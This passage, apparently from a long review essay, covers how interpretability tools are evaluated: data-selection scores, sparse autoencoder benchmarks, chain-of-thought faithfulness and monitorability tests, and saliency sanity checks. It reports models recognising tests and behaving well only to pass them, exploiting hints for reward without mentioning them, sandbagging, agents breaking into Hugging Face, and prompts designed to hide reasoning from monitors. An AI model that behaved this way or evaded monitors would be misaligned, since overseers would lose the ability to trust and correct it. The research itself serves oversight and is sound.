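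This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns a user who sees one score per piece of data. But the Shapley values for a single validation example could be ambiguous in the same way. To rule this out, Tian and colleagues assume that a training example never helps with a given validation example in one group and harms it in another. They then prove that if the total score is high enough, the model usually gets the validation example right. When 400 examples are selected out of 2,000 and the other quantities have plausible values, the chance of error is at most about 0.4%.

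On one dataset, at most 0.16% of the sampled contributions of any training example violated the assumption. This is encouraging, but adding one training example usually doesn't change a prediction, so violations would probably be rare even if many examples had inconsistent effects when they did change one.

The axioms' effects also depend on how people use the scores. Shapley's Symmetry axiom requires identical examples to get identical scores, so someone who keeps the highest-scoring examples will tend to select both copies or neither. NASH changes only the selection rule, and with it the axiom does no harm, because once the first copy is selected, the second adds little to the total.

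Tian and colleagues tested NASH with logistic regression on three standard datasets and with two language models, BERT and Llama-2-7B, on three text tasks. In these main experiments, NASH substantially outperformed Data Shapley and random selection at every selection size, and it generally did so in additional experiments. On the text tasks, it also outperformed three methods that estimate the influence of single training examples. When the researchers added wrong labels, Data Shapley improved relative to random selection, as expected, but NASH remained ahead.

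Both the combination rule and the Shapley values seem to matter in NASH. Replacing the rule with a plain sum turns NASH back into Data Shapley, which did worse. NASH also did worse when it kept the rule but replaced Shapley values with the effect of removing one example from the full dataset. Shapley's averaging over many groups therefore seems to provide useful information for this task, even though the usual way of applying it wastes that information.

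The extra computation is small once the Shapley values are available. Selecting 10,000 of 20,000 training examples, with 5,000 validation examples, took less than a minute. Estimating the values takes much more computation. Llama-2-7B, the largest model in the tests, is also small by current standards.

The experiments measure accuracy on the same validation set used to compute the scores, so the gains could be smaller on new data. The choice of validation set matters even more for an auditor. If the validation X-rays come from the same hospitals as the training data, relying on the hospital tag as a shortcut will raise accuracy, and NASH will favour the training examples that teach this shortcut.

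## Do better scores on sparse autoencoder metrics mean better tools?

People who build sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seldom prove anything about them. They usually rank SAEs by how accurately each one reconstructs a model's activations and how few features it needs to do so. Researchers can check these measures, as they can axioms, without asking what the SAE is for. The measures aren't axioms, though, because nobody requires an SAE to reach a particular score.

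### The training objective

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $x$ into a list $h$ of feature strengths, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an approximate activation $\hat{x}$. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write the standard version as

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D,$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1.$$

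Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to make $\mathcal{L}$ small. The first term of $\mathcal{L}$ is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature strengths, which pushes the SAE to leave most features at zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much this term counts relative to the first. For example, if activating one more feature at a strength of 0.5 reduces the squared error by 0.3, doing so lowers $\mathcal{L}$ only when $\lambda$ is below 0.6. Several newer designs drop the second term and keep only a set number of the strongest features.

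Researchers then report the average number of active features, called L0, next to a measure of reconstruction. One such measure is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always guesses the average activation. Another is the loss recovered,

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the language model's usual error in predicting the next token, $H^*$ is its error when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its error when zeros replace it. With errors of 2.0, 2.2 and 12, the SAE recovers 98% of the loss.

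The argument for these measures is that an SAE with only a few active features should reconstruct badly if its features point in the wrong directions. Good reconstruction would then be evidence that the dictionary contains the directions the model uses. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could give every activation its own feature. It would reconstruct perfectly with one active feature at a time, and we would learn nothing from it. Feature absorption is a less extreme case, in which reconstruction can be perfect even though a general feature fails to activate on some inputs where it should.

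Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the argument on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. In the more realistic version, some directions were far more common than others. Four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the directions the SAEs recovered were among the most common. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while the closely related BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about two-thirds of the variance.

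### What the measures taught one team

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping to find an interpretable representation of any activation. In December 2025, the team wrote that its progress had been much slower than it could have been, because it had judged SAEs by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. New designs reduced the reconstruction error, but nobody knew how low it had to be, or what a lower but still substantial error meant for anyone using the SAE.

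The team learned more from tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than one built on raw activations, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing a body of knowledge from a model without damaging the rest. The team then gave SAEs a lower priority. This is one group's recollection, not a controlled comparison of research strategies, but the failed prediction is still clear evidence about the belief behind it.

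In the team's main example, the misalignment rate on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic researchers partly suppressed this awareness through steering, by subtracting a vector for it from the model's activations. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

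SAEs did no better than the simple steering vector at this job, although the DeepMind team says that in 2024 it would have predicted SAEs would make such steering easier. The result is more informative about the methods than about Claude, because nobody knows the true rate of misalignment. The vector might also have carried some concept related to misbehaviour and so caused part of the 8%. The DeepMind team doubts this but thinks it is important to check.

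### Replacing two measures with eight

SAEBench keeps reconstruction as one of eight measures. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 features, on the small language models Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Some of the measures need explaining:

- Automated interpretability: a language model describes a feature from examples, then uses the description to predict which new texts activate it.
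- Sparse probing: a simple classifier tries to detect a known concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from one or a few features.
- RAVEL: researchers change features to make the model place Paris in Japan, and check that it still believes Parisians speak French.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR): researchers train a classifier of professions on data in which profession and gender go together, then switch off the features most linked to gender. The score measures how far this removes the bias.
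- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP): researchers switch off the features for one class and check that only the classifier for that class gets worse.

Matryoshka SAEs, the nested dictionaries designed to reduce absorption, ranked in the middle on reconstruction, but on Gemma-2-2B, with 40 to 200 active features, they were best on five of the eight measures. Their advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because so small a model barely represents the relevant concepts. Larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction and automated interpretability, but for most designs they made absorption worse and lowered the SCR score. Choosing a design or size by reconstruction alone would therefore often have been a poor choice for these other purposes.

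The replacement measures also need validating. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) does this by stating requirements for them, in effect using axioms to check tests. A good measure should give the same SAE nearly the same score each time, rise as an SAE trains, separate different SAEs by more than its own noise, rank them consistently under different settings, and track an SAE's true quality where that is known.

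SCR and TPP failed several of these requirements. With 500 features switched off, both metrics' scores fell as training went on, as though an untrained SAE were better. Chanin, who also co-authored SAEBench, then used artificial activations built from known directions. He built a perfect SAE from those directions, and SCR ranked it below 11 of 35 trained ones. With ten features switched off, TPP scores had about zero correlation with how closely an SAE's features matched the true directions.

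SCR is a small planted-flaw test with a known bias and a measurable repair, yet it ranked a perfect tool below flawed ones, so a known answer is not enough to make a task test sound. Chanin's results also weaken the case for nested dictionaries, since SCR and TPP were two of the five measures on which they won. Their wins on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing remain, but of these three measures Chanin left only absorption out of the audit, treating it as a check for one specific fault.

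Reconstruction has an advantage in telling similar SAEs apart. Chanin trained four similar nested SAEs three times each and tested whether 34 measures could distinguish the four versions. Only seven could do so with any confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. Developers who make small changes need a precise signal, which helps explain why they kept using reconstruction. The most reliable of the other measures was a larger version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five.

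### Detecting and steering known concepts

Those 113 datasets come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Each dataset labels texts with the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. The researchers tested whether SAEs would help someone who already had the usual methods. For each dataset, they trained five standard kinds of classifier on the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B, chose the best on validation data, and recorded its score on test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE-based classifiers among the options.

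With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE-based classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding an option can lower the score because the classifier that does best on validation data isn't always the best on new data. The researchers expected SAEs to be more useful under difficult conditions, but found no average benefit when examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. When some of the labels were wrong, SAE-based classifiers did worse than logistic regression, a standard simple classifier, trained on the raw activations.

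SAE-based classifiers also tended to do worse on unfamiliar data. For example, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with a 0.99 chance of ranking a text that contained it above one that didn't. That chance fell to 0.64 when the texts were translated into French, because the feature responded strongly to the English phrase but not at all to the French one. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", didn't indicate this limit.

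Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant. More than a year of improvements, many aimed at reconstruction, therefore produced little measurable gain on this task. Nanda and Engels worked on both this paper and the DeepMind retrospective, so the paper overlaps with the evidence behind the DeepMind team's verdict.

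The researchers tried to explain why an earlier result, unlike theirs, had slightly favoured SAEs. When they let SAE-based classifiers use the whole text but gave standard ones only the last token, the SAE-based classifiers did better on 19.6% of datasets. That figure fell to 8.7% when the standard methods also had a good way to use the whole text. A task test can therefore make a tool look better than it is if the alternative is weak.

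Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both detection and steering in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0. The table gives averages over two layers in each of two Gemma models.

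| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | Not tested |

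Difference in means, one of the simplest steering vectors, is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. It beat the SAE at both tasks. Integrated gradients, which satisfies all six axioms for attribution, did worse than chance at detection. It isn't normally used for detection, so this result is only weak evidence against it as an attribution method, but the axioms give no indication that it would do badly here.

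Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAE's failure to its labels, which an automated system wrote. Their results support this for detection, where using labelled examples to choose the feature raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the same change did not improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up on the point about labels by running posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma-2-9B. They looked for SAE features whose activity matched the tags users had given the posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches that also passed a check for influence on the model's output. On several forums, steering with these features came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but stayed below prompting.

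This is a real improvement, but the comparison favours the SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which the SAE had a well-matched feature, whereas the LoRA score was measured on AxBench's own concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels, which suggests that these labels were easier. Their strongest result is that steered answers included the intended concept almost as reliably as prompted ones, so the features do cause what their new labels describe.

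They also found that SAEs with many active features steered about as well as SAEs with around ten. If that holds up, sparsity makes little difference to steering, even though training for it increases reconstruction error.

### Scores on random networks

A measure of how well a tool explains a trained model should give a much lower score for a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with the weights replaced by random numbers of similar size. For each SAE, they took 100 features and tested whether a language model could use each feature's description to recognise where that feature was active.

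On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and their explained variance was often similar. A control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector scored near chance, so the test did detect a complete lack of structure. On smaller models, random versions scored relatively low, which agrees with earlier work on a one-layer model.

These SAEs may have described the random networks correctly. Even with random weights, the same word tends to produce similar activations, so an SAE can find a feature for that word and a language model can describe it accurately. But the high score is not evidence of what a network learned in training.

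Heap and colleagues found a measure that did separate the two. If a share $p_t$ of a feature's total activity falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

Entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to one token and 3 for a feature that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, it rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there represent more abstract things. In the random models, it generally stayed lower. Entropy can't serve as a quality score by itself, because the meaningless control had high entropy throughout.

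Korznikov and colleagues kept the real language model and made part of the SAE random. In one version, each decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. These SAEs nearly matched ordinary ones, with an explained variance of 0.79 compared with 0.85 and an automated interpretability score of 0.88 against 0.90. They did as well as ordinary SAEs or better on the RAVEL benchmark.

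However, these SAEs could still learn a great deal under this constraint. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. An SAE direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach 0.6 with almost any target. When the researchers froze the decoder completely, explained variance fell to 0.58 and RAVEL fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6, so both measures are sensitive to the stricter constraint.

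The evidence against sparse probing is stronger. An SAE with random decoder directions scored 0.70, the same as an ordinary one, but this comparison is unfair because probing uses only the encoder, which had trained normally. When the encoder was frozen at random values instead, the score fell only to 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Among tens of thousands of random features, some will match a concept by chance.

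Repeating the training is another way to compare an SAE with chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* trains SAEs from different random starting points and compares their dictionaries. It reports that, with limited training, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between the dictionaries is within 1.5% of that expected between random ones.

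### Finding what nobody was looking for

Defenders of SAEs can reply that most of these tasks start from a concept someone has already named, while the main use of an SAE is to find concepts nobody specified. With labelled examples of a concept, an engineer can train a classifier or compute a steering vector, and it would be surprising if an SAE, which is trained without labels, did better.

The DeepMind team largely accepts this. It still regards SAEs as a powerful tool for discovery, and credits them with revealing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. Researchers also used a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, to discover that a model was planning ahead. The team remains interested in SAEs for auditing, where the evidence so far is mixed.

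Kantamneni and colleagues made two small discoveries using SAEs. One SAE feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, but it was active on many that a standard dataset labels as grammatical. Three language models then classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the dataset's label on 25%. Another feature, which responded mainly to full stops, separated human-written from AI-written texts in a second dataset. The AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop.

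The researchers don't count these as successes for SAEs, because they later got the same results with logistic regression. That seems a little harsh, since they ran the logistic regression only after they knew what was wrong with the datasets. But looking at examples where a classifier disagrees with the labels is a common way to check a dataset, so someone might well have found the bad labels without an SAE. Settling the question would require giving some people an SAE and others a standard classifier, with datasets whose faults neither group knew, and counting the faults each group found.

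The usual measures are also least informative when SAEs are used for discovery. Suppose a concept is active on one input in 100,000 and contributes a vector of length 1 to the activation. An SAE that misses it entirely adds about 0.00001 to its average squared error. It could offset that by representing a concept active on one input in 100 slightly better, cutting the squared error on those inputs by 0.001. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, the SAEs missed almost all the rare directions but still had respectable reconstruction scores. A larger dictionary can capture more concepts, but an auditor looking for a rare fault can't tell from the reconstruction score whether the dictionary contains it.

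## Can an explanation fail a faithfulness test and still be useful? The case of chain of thought

Sparse autoencoders scored well on reconstruction but often did poorly on practical tasks. Chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers, shows the opposite pattern. It often fails the usual test of faithfulness, yet it helps overseers catch bad behaviour.

Developers use other language models to monitor a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble. OpenAI, for example, looks for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, no such monitor was running. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report OpenAI's view that a monitor would probably have caught them.

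Researchers can prove that integrated gradients satisfies an axiom, but they can't prove this for a chain of thought, because the model writes the text and can write anything. They can only measure how often a chain of thought meets a requirement.

### The hint test

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. Researchers can't observe that reasoning directly, so they plant a cause and see whether the model mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. They keep the cases in which the model switches to A. The faithfulness score is

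$$\Pr\big[\text{the reasoning mentions the hint} \;\big|\; \text{the hint changes the answer}\big].$$

This is close to the axiom Sensitivity(a), with the unhinted question as the baseline and a mention in place of the nonzero score.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to questions from two standard exams, including a user's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and information that the model should not have had, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers improved the faithfulness scores a little, then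 stopped helping. A model that learned through such training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights and found faithfulness scores from 39.7% to 89.9%, so not all reasoning models score low. The score also depends on how mentions are identified. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

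*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A network does many things at once, and a short text has to leave some of them out. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. This is a fair criticism of the label "unfaithful", but an omission can still matter a great deal if the missing item changed the answer.

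*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports unfaithfulness on ordinary questions with no planted hint. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time.

### Clues that take some working out

The evaluation organisation METR replied to this line of work in August 2025 with *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, which starts from a version of the hint test in Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The hints in that test state the answer, so a model can use them without writing anything down. METR suspected that the result would change if the model had to reason about the hint.

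METR first fixed a flaw in the older test, in which a model could switch to the hinted answer by luck. Without a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 16 of 52 questions right on a second attempt after failing them on the first. METR therefore used hard maths problems with whole-number answers and kept only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model then succeeded with a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

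They wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One, in a note about a software change, gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. To measure difficulty, they asked each model to solve the clue without reasoning first and recorded how often it succeeded. They called a clue trivial if the model succeeded at least 99% of the time, and counted it as requiring a chain of thought if the model succeeded at most 1% of the time. All three of the original hints they tested were trivial.

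They also relaxed the criterion so that a chain of thought passed if it mentioned the clue or contained every major step from the clue to the answer. Among 21,272 runs with clues that required reasoning, they found only three that plausibly failed, and even in those the model may have solved the original problem.

METR then tested OpenAI's o3 as a monitor. o3 was given the maths problem and the other model's reasoning and answer, but not the clue, and had to classify whether that model had used one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on trivial clues, even though the models often failed to mention them. This is probably because a model can't write a convincing solution to a problem it can't solve. It might much more easily write a convincing argument for whatever answer the professor prefers.

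These rates would not be good enough for some uses. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, the monitor would raise about 38 false alarms for every real case it found. The experiment also made detection easier in some ways. The models ignored many clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used an unusual prompt that pushed them to use the clues. Runs with and without clues came from different prompts and problems, and the monitor may have picked up on those differences.

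In a further test, expert prompters spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide what they were doing. One prompt told the model to think like a caveman who feels answers from trees and stars. The model calculated the remainder when 56,892 is divided by 100, then claimed to have counted 92 stars. That claim misstates where the number came from, but the calculation is still visible in its reasoning. None of the prompts got past the monitor, partly because they made the reasoning look strange.

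### A false story and a correct verdict

METR gives a made-up example of reasoning that meets one criterion but fails the other. A model faces a hard problem along with a clue that says the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. After getting stuck, it writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2 to get 16, wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. The reasoning never mentions the clue and gives a false source for the numbers, so it fails the hint test. But someone who sees only the problem and the reasoning can tell that the arithmetic is unrelated to the problem and infer that the model got the answer from somewhere else.

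*Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, December 2025) proposed a way to measure this kind of success. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can use a model's reasoning to predict a property of interest about the model's behaviour. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model, because the reasoning text must contain the relevant information and the monitor must be able to understand it.

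Their measure, g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases the monitor flags by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25. Suppose we test 100 runs with a clue and 100 without. The first column below uses a clue that needs arithmetic, like the one above. The second uses a professor's opinion on a question with plausible arguments for several answers. The numbers are invented.

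| | Clue that needs arithmetic | Professor's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a clue in which the reasoning mentions it | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Runs with a clue that the monitor flags | 95 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Runs without a clue that the monitor clears | 96 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| Hint test score | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| g-mean² | 0.91 | 0.29 |

The hint test gives both cases the same score, although a monitor would be useful in only one of them.

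Guan and colleagues think faithfulness is too strict a requirement, and hard or impossible to measure. Their example is a model that multiplies long numbers without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. The text omits a step of the computation, but any monitor that knows the same fact can follow it.

OpenAI has three kinds of evaluation. In the first, researchers change the prompt and check whether the monitor can detect the effect. In the second, the monitor has to identify how the model reached its answer. In the third, it has to identify a property of the outcome, such as whether the model cheated on an impossible programming task.

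The first kind requires a reliable estimate of how much the change to the prompt mattered. If a hint raises the rate of one answer from 20% to 80%, it accounts for only three-quarters of those answers, and the monitor can't be expected to find its influence in the rest. Guan and colleagues estimate each rate from 30 samples and exclude problems where the change had no positive effect. But when there is no true effect, about half of the estimated effects will be above zero by chance, so many of these problems were not excluded.

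This once caused a false alarm. During one training run, the score for detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, seemed to fall. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging on these problems, so the monitor was looking for it in answers that were simply wrong. The researchers now use one part of the samples to choose the problems and the other part to compute the score. With this correction, too few problems remained late in training to report a score.

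### What monitoring scores leave out

A monitoring score covers only the behaviours that the testers chose. A monitor with a g-mean² of 0.9 for cheating on programming tasks may be useless for a model that screens job applicants and gives women lower ratings. The model could do that without writing out any reasoning, and its chain of thought might mention only experience and qualifications. METR accepts that the text may give no sign of simple behaviours like this one, flattery, or subtle changes when a model is under test. The hint test measures how often a model leaves a known influence unmentioned, so a low faithfulness score is a reason not to treat silence about a cause as evidence that the cause was absent. This concern is realistic, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised tests without mentioning it.

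The hint test covers only one of the three forms of unfaithfulness that Davies and Bearman list, in which the model makes up a justification after it has settled on an answer. In the second, the model needs the extra computation that comes with writing, but the words don't reflect that computation. Researchers check for this by altering or cutting the text and seeing whether performance falls as expected. In the third, the model hides information in its choice of words. If rewording the text without changing its apparent meaning makes the model do worse, the model was relying partly on the exact wording. A monitor could keep a high score on familiar behaviours while either of the last two problems developed.

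A monitor may also score well without relying on the reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave models factual questions with hints from an authority. On a small set of cases, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but so did a rule based only on the final answer. To show that reading the chain of thought helps, testers need to compare the monitor with one that can't read it.

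Their other study illustrates the opposite failure, in which reasoning is faithful but of little use because the monitor can't tell whether it is sound. Models analysed computer code for security flaws, and a jury of three language models judged the analyses. There was some evidence that the stated reasoning of one model, DeepSeek-14B, was connected to its internal computation. Removing the direction in its activations most associated with identifying a flaw changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. Yet the jury, which also had the correct answers, gave the right label to only 42% of this model's analyses. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have been right for 53%.

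### Current models need to write less

METR's reassuring result applies to behaviour that a model can't manage without a chain of thought. METR expected this class of behaviour to shrink as models improved, and it has. In UK AI Security Institute tests covered by a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Many of the clues that required written reasoning in 2025 would probably be trivial for Astra, so the low scores on trivial hints now apply to a wider range of behaviour.

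OpenAI found a similar result in its own tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Most of this decline disappears when Astra reasons for longer, except in a few test settings, including one on destructive actions. Monitors that read only Astra's actions do better than they did with GPT-5.6 Sol, but monitors that read everything generally do worse, so the better evidence from actions has not made up for the information missing from the reasoning.

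The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve what a model can do without written reasoning. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought, although they consider performance without written reasoning an imperfect proxy for monitorability. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK institute report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

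Google DeepMind also describes its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models, but says the model's reasoning is still legible and informative. Outsiders can't easily compare the companies' claims. Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use different tasks and measures for monitoring, and that none reports a set of faithfulness tests that covers all three forms of unfaithfulness.

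## What a test on planted flaws can miss

Most task tests so far rely on an answer that researchers planted in the model, such as a hospital tag, a hidden objective or a hint. Someone who prefers formal requirements can accept all those results and still doubt that they predict how a tool will perform on a fault nobody planted.

### Tools that ignore the model

A tool can mark a planted flaw correctly without using anything the model has learned. On the flawed bone-age classifiers, guided backpropagation marked the known tag better than the other three attribution methods. But a tag is sharp-edged lettering, so a program that only traced the edges in the X-ray would mark it too. An engineer who expected to see a tag might be satisfied with either result.

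Four years before that study, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a heatmap must change when random numbers replace the network's weights, a requirement that excludes such tools. This check requires neither a planted flaw nor knowledge of the correct heatmap. The researchers randomised the weights of Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, in 17 steps, starting at the output and working back until no learned weights were left. After each step they compared the new heatmap with the original. They repeated the test on smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing.

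| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient; GradCAM, which scores coarse regions using a late layer | The heatmap changes |
| Guided backpropagation; Guided GradCAM, which multiplies it by GradCAM | The heatmap hardly changes |
| Integrated gradients; gradient times input | The object's outline remains, but the signs of the scores lose any relation to the original |

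They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can't have learned what a 0 looks like in general, yet guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

Simple arithmetic explains the last row of the table. With a black baseline, both methods give black pixels a score of zero whatever the weights are. Suppose half of an image's pixels are black and half are white, and two networks have completely unrelated random gradients. If we multiply gradient by input, ignore the signs and rank the pixels by score, both networks put all the black pixels at the bottom. With ranks scaled from 0 to 1, the gap between black and white pixels contributes 1/16 to the variance of the ranks, and the random order among the white pixels adds 1/96. The rank correlation between the two heatmaps is therefore

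$$\frac{1/16}{1/16 + 1/96} = \frac{6}{7} \approx 0.86.$$

The correlation is zero when the signs are included, but an engineer looking at a heatmap that shows only the size of each score would think the two networks agree.

A random network can also outline objects through its architecture. For example, a network might slide one 3-by-3 filter over an image, apply a ReLU at each position and add up the results. Nine filter positions cover each pixel, and the pixel's gradient is the sum of the filter weights that fall on it at the positions where the ReLU is active. In an even patch of the image, the ReLU is active at all nine positions or at none, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. At an edge, it is active at only some of them, so the gradient changes. A heatmap of the gradients therefore shows edges even if the filter is random.

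Integrated gradients satisfies all six axioms and still produces convincing heatmaps for a random network that has learned nothing. Completeness holds for this network because the scores add up to the change in its output. But Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every heatmap to run from −1 to 1 before displaying it, and they point out that a viewer usually can't see the total anyway.

A later paper disputed how much a failure on this test means. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result depends on the images. Its tests used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and networks trained to recognise only one of them. The heatmaps marked the object that mattered and looked different from those of a random network, so guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. A photograph of a single bird is a less informative test because a trained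 network may use the bird while a random one responds to its edges, which makes the two heatmaps look alike.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the method of randomising can matter as well. It also suggests that random weights make a network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, some heatmaps may change because of the noise, which would make a pass less convincing.

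These disputes are a good reason not to reject a method after one failure. But the case against using guided backpropagation on the bone-age X-rays still stands, because it also gave the worst false alarms there. Passing the test proves little, since a program that turned the weights into meaningless static would also pass. A low similarity after randomisation shows only that the heatmaps depend on the weights, yet *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) infers from it that its heatmaps mark "indeed what the model sees".

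People who favour task tests can reply that a well-designed task test catches the same fault. The bone-age study caught it by including normal classifiers, and the trojan study by including an edge detector. I think they are right, so a test on flawed models alone is not enough. But randomising the weights takes much less compute than training a second set of models, so there is little reason to skip it.

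### Traces of the planting

A planted flaw may also be easier to find than a natural one because of how researchers plant it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 language models that they or other researchers had trained on a narrow topic. Twenty of the models had learned false facts from invented documents, six gave bad advice on subjects such as medicine, six hid a secret word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

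The researchers ran each model, and the version from before the narrow training, on 10,000 ordinary web texts that had nothing to do with the topic. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big[h_j^{\text{after}}(x) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x)\big]$$

Here $h_j(x)$ is the activation at token $j$ of text $x$ in the middle layer, and $N$ is 10,000. To translate this average into words, they inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat words and recorded the model's predictions. For the model with a preference for cats, the ten most likely predictions included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also added the average to the model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. With this addition, a model trained on false facts about baking responded to a request for a joke with baking instructions.

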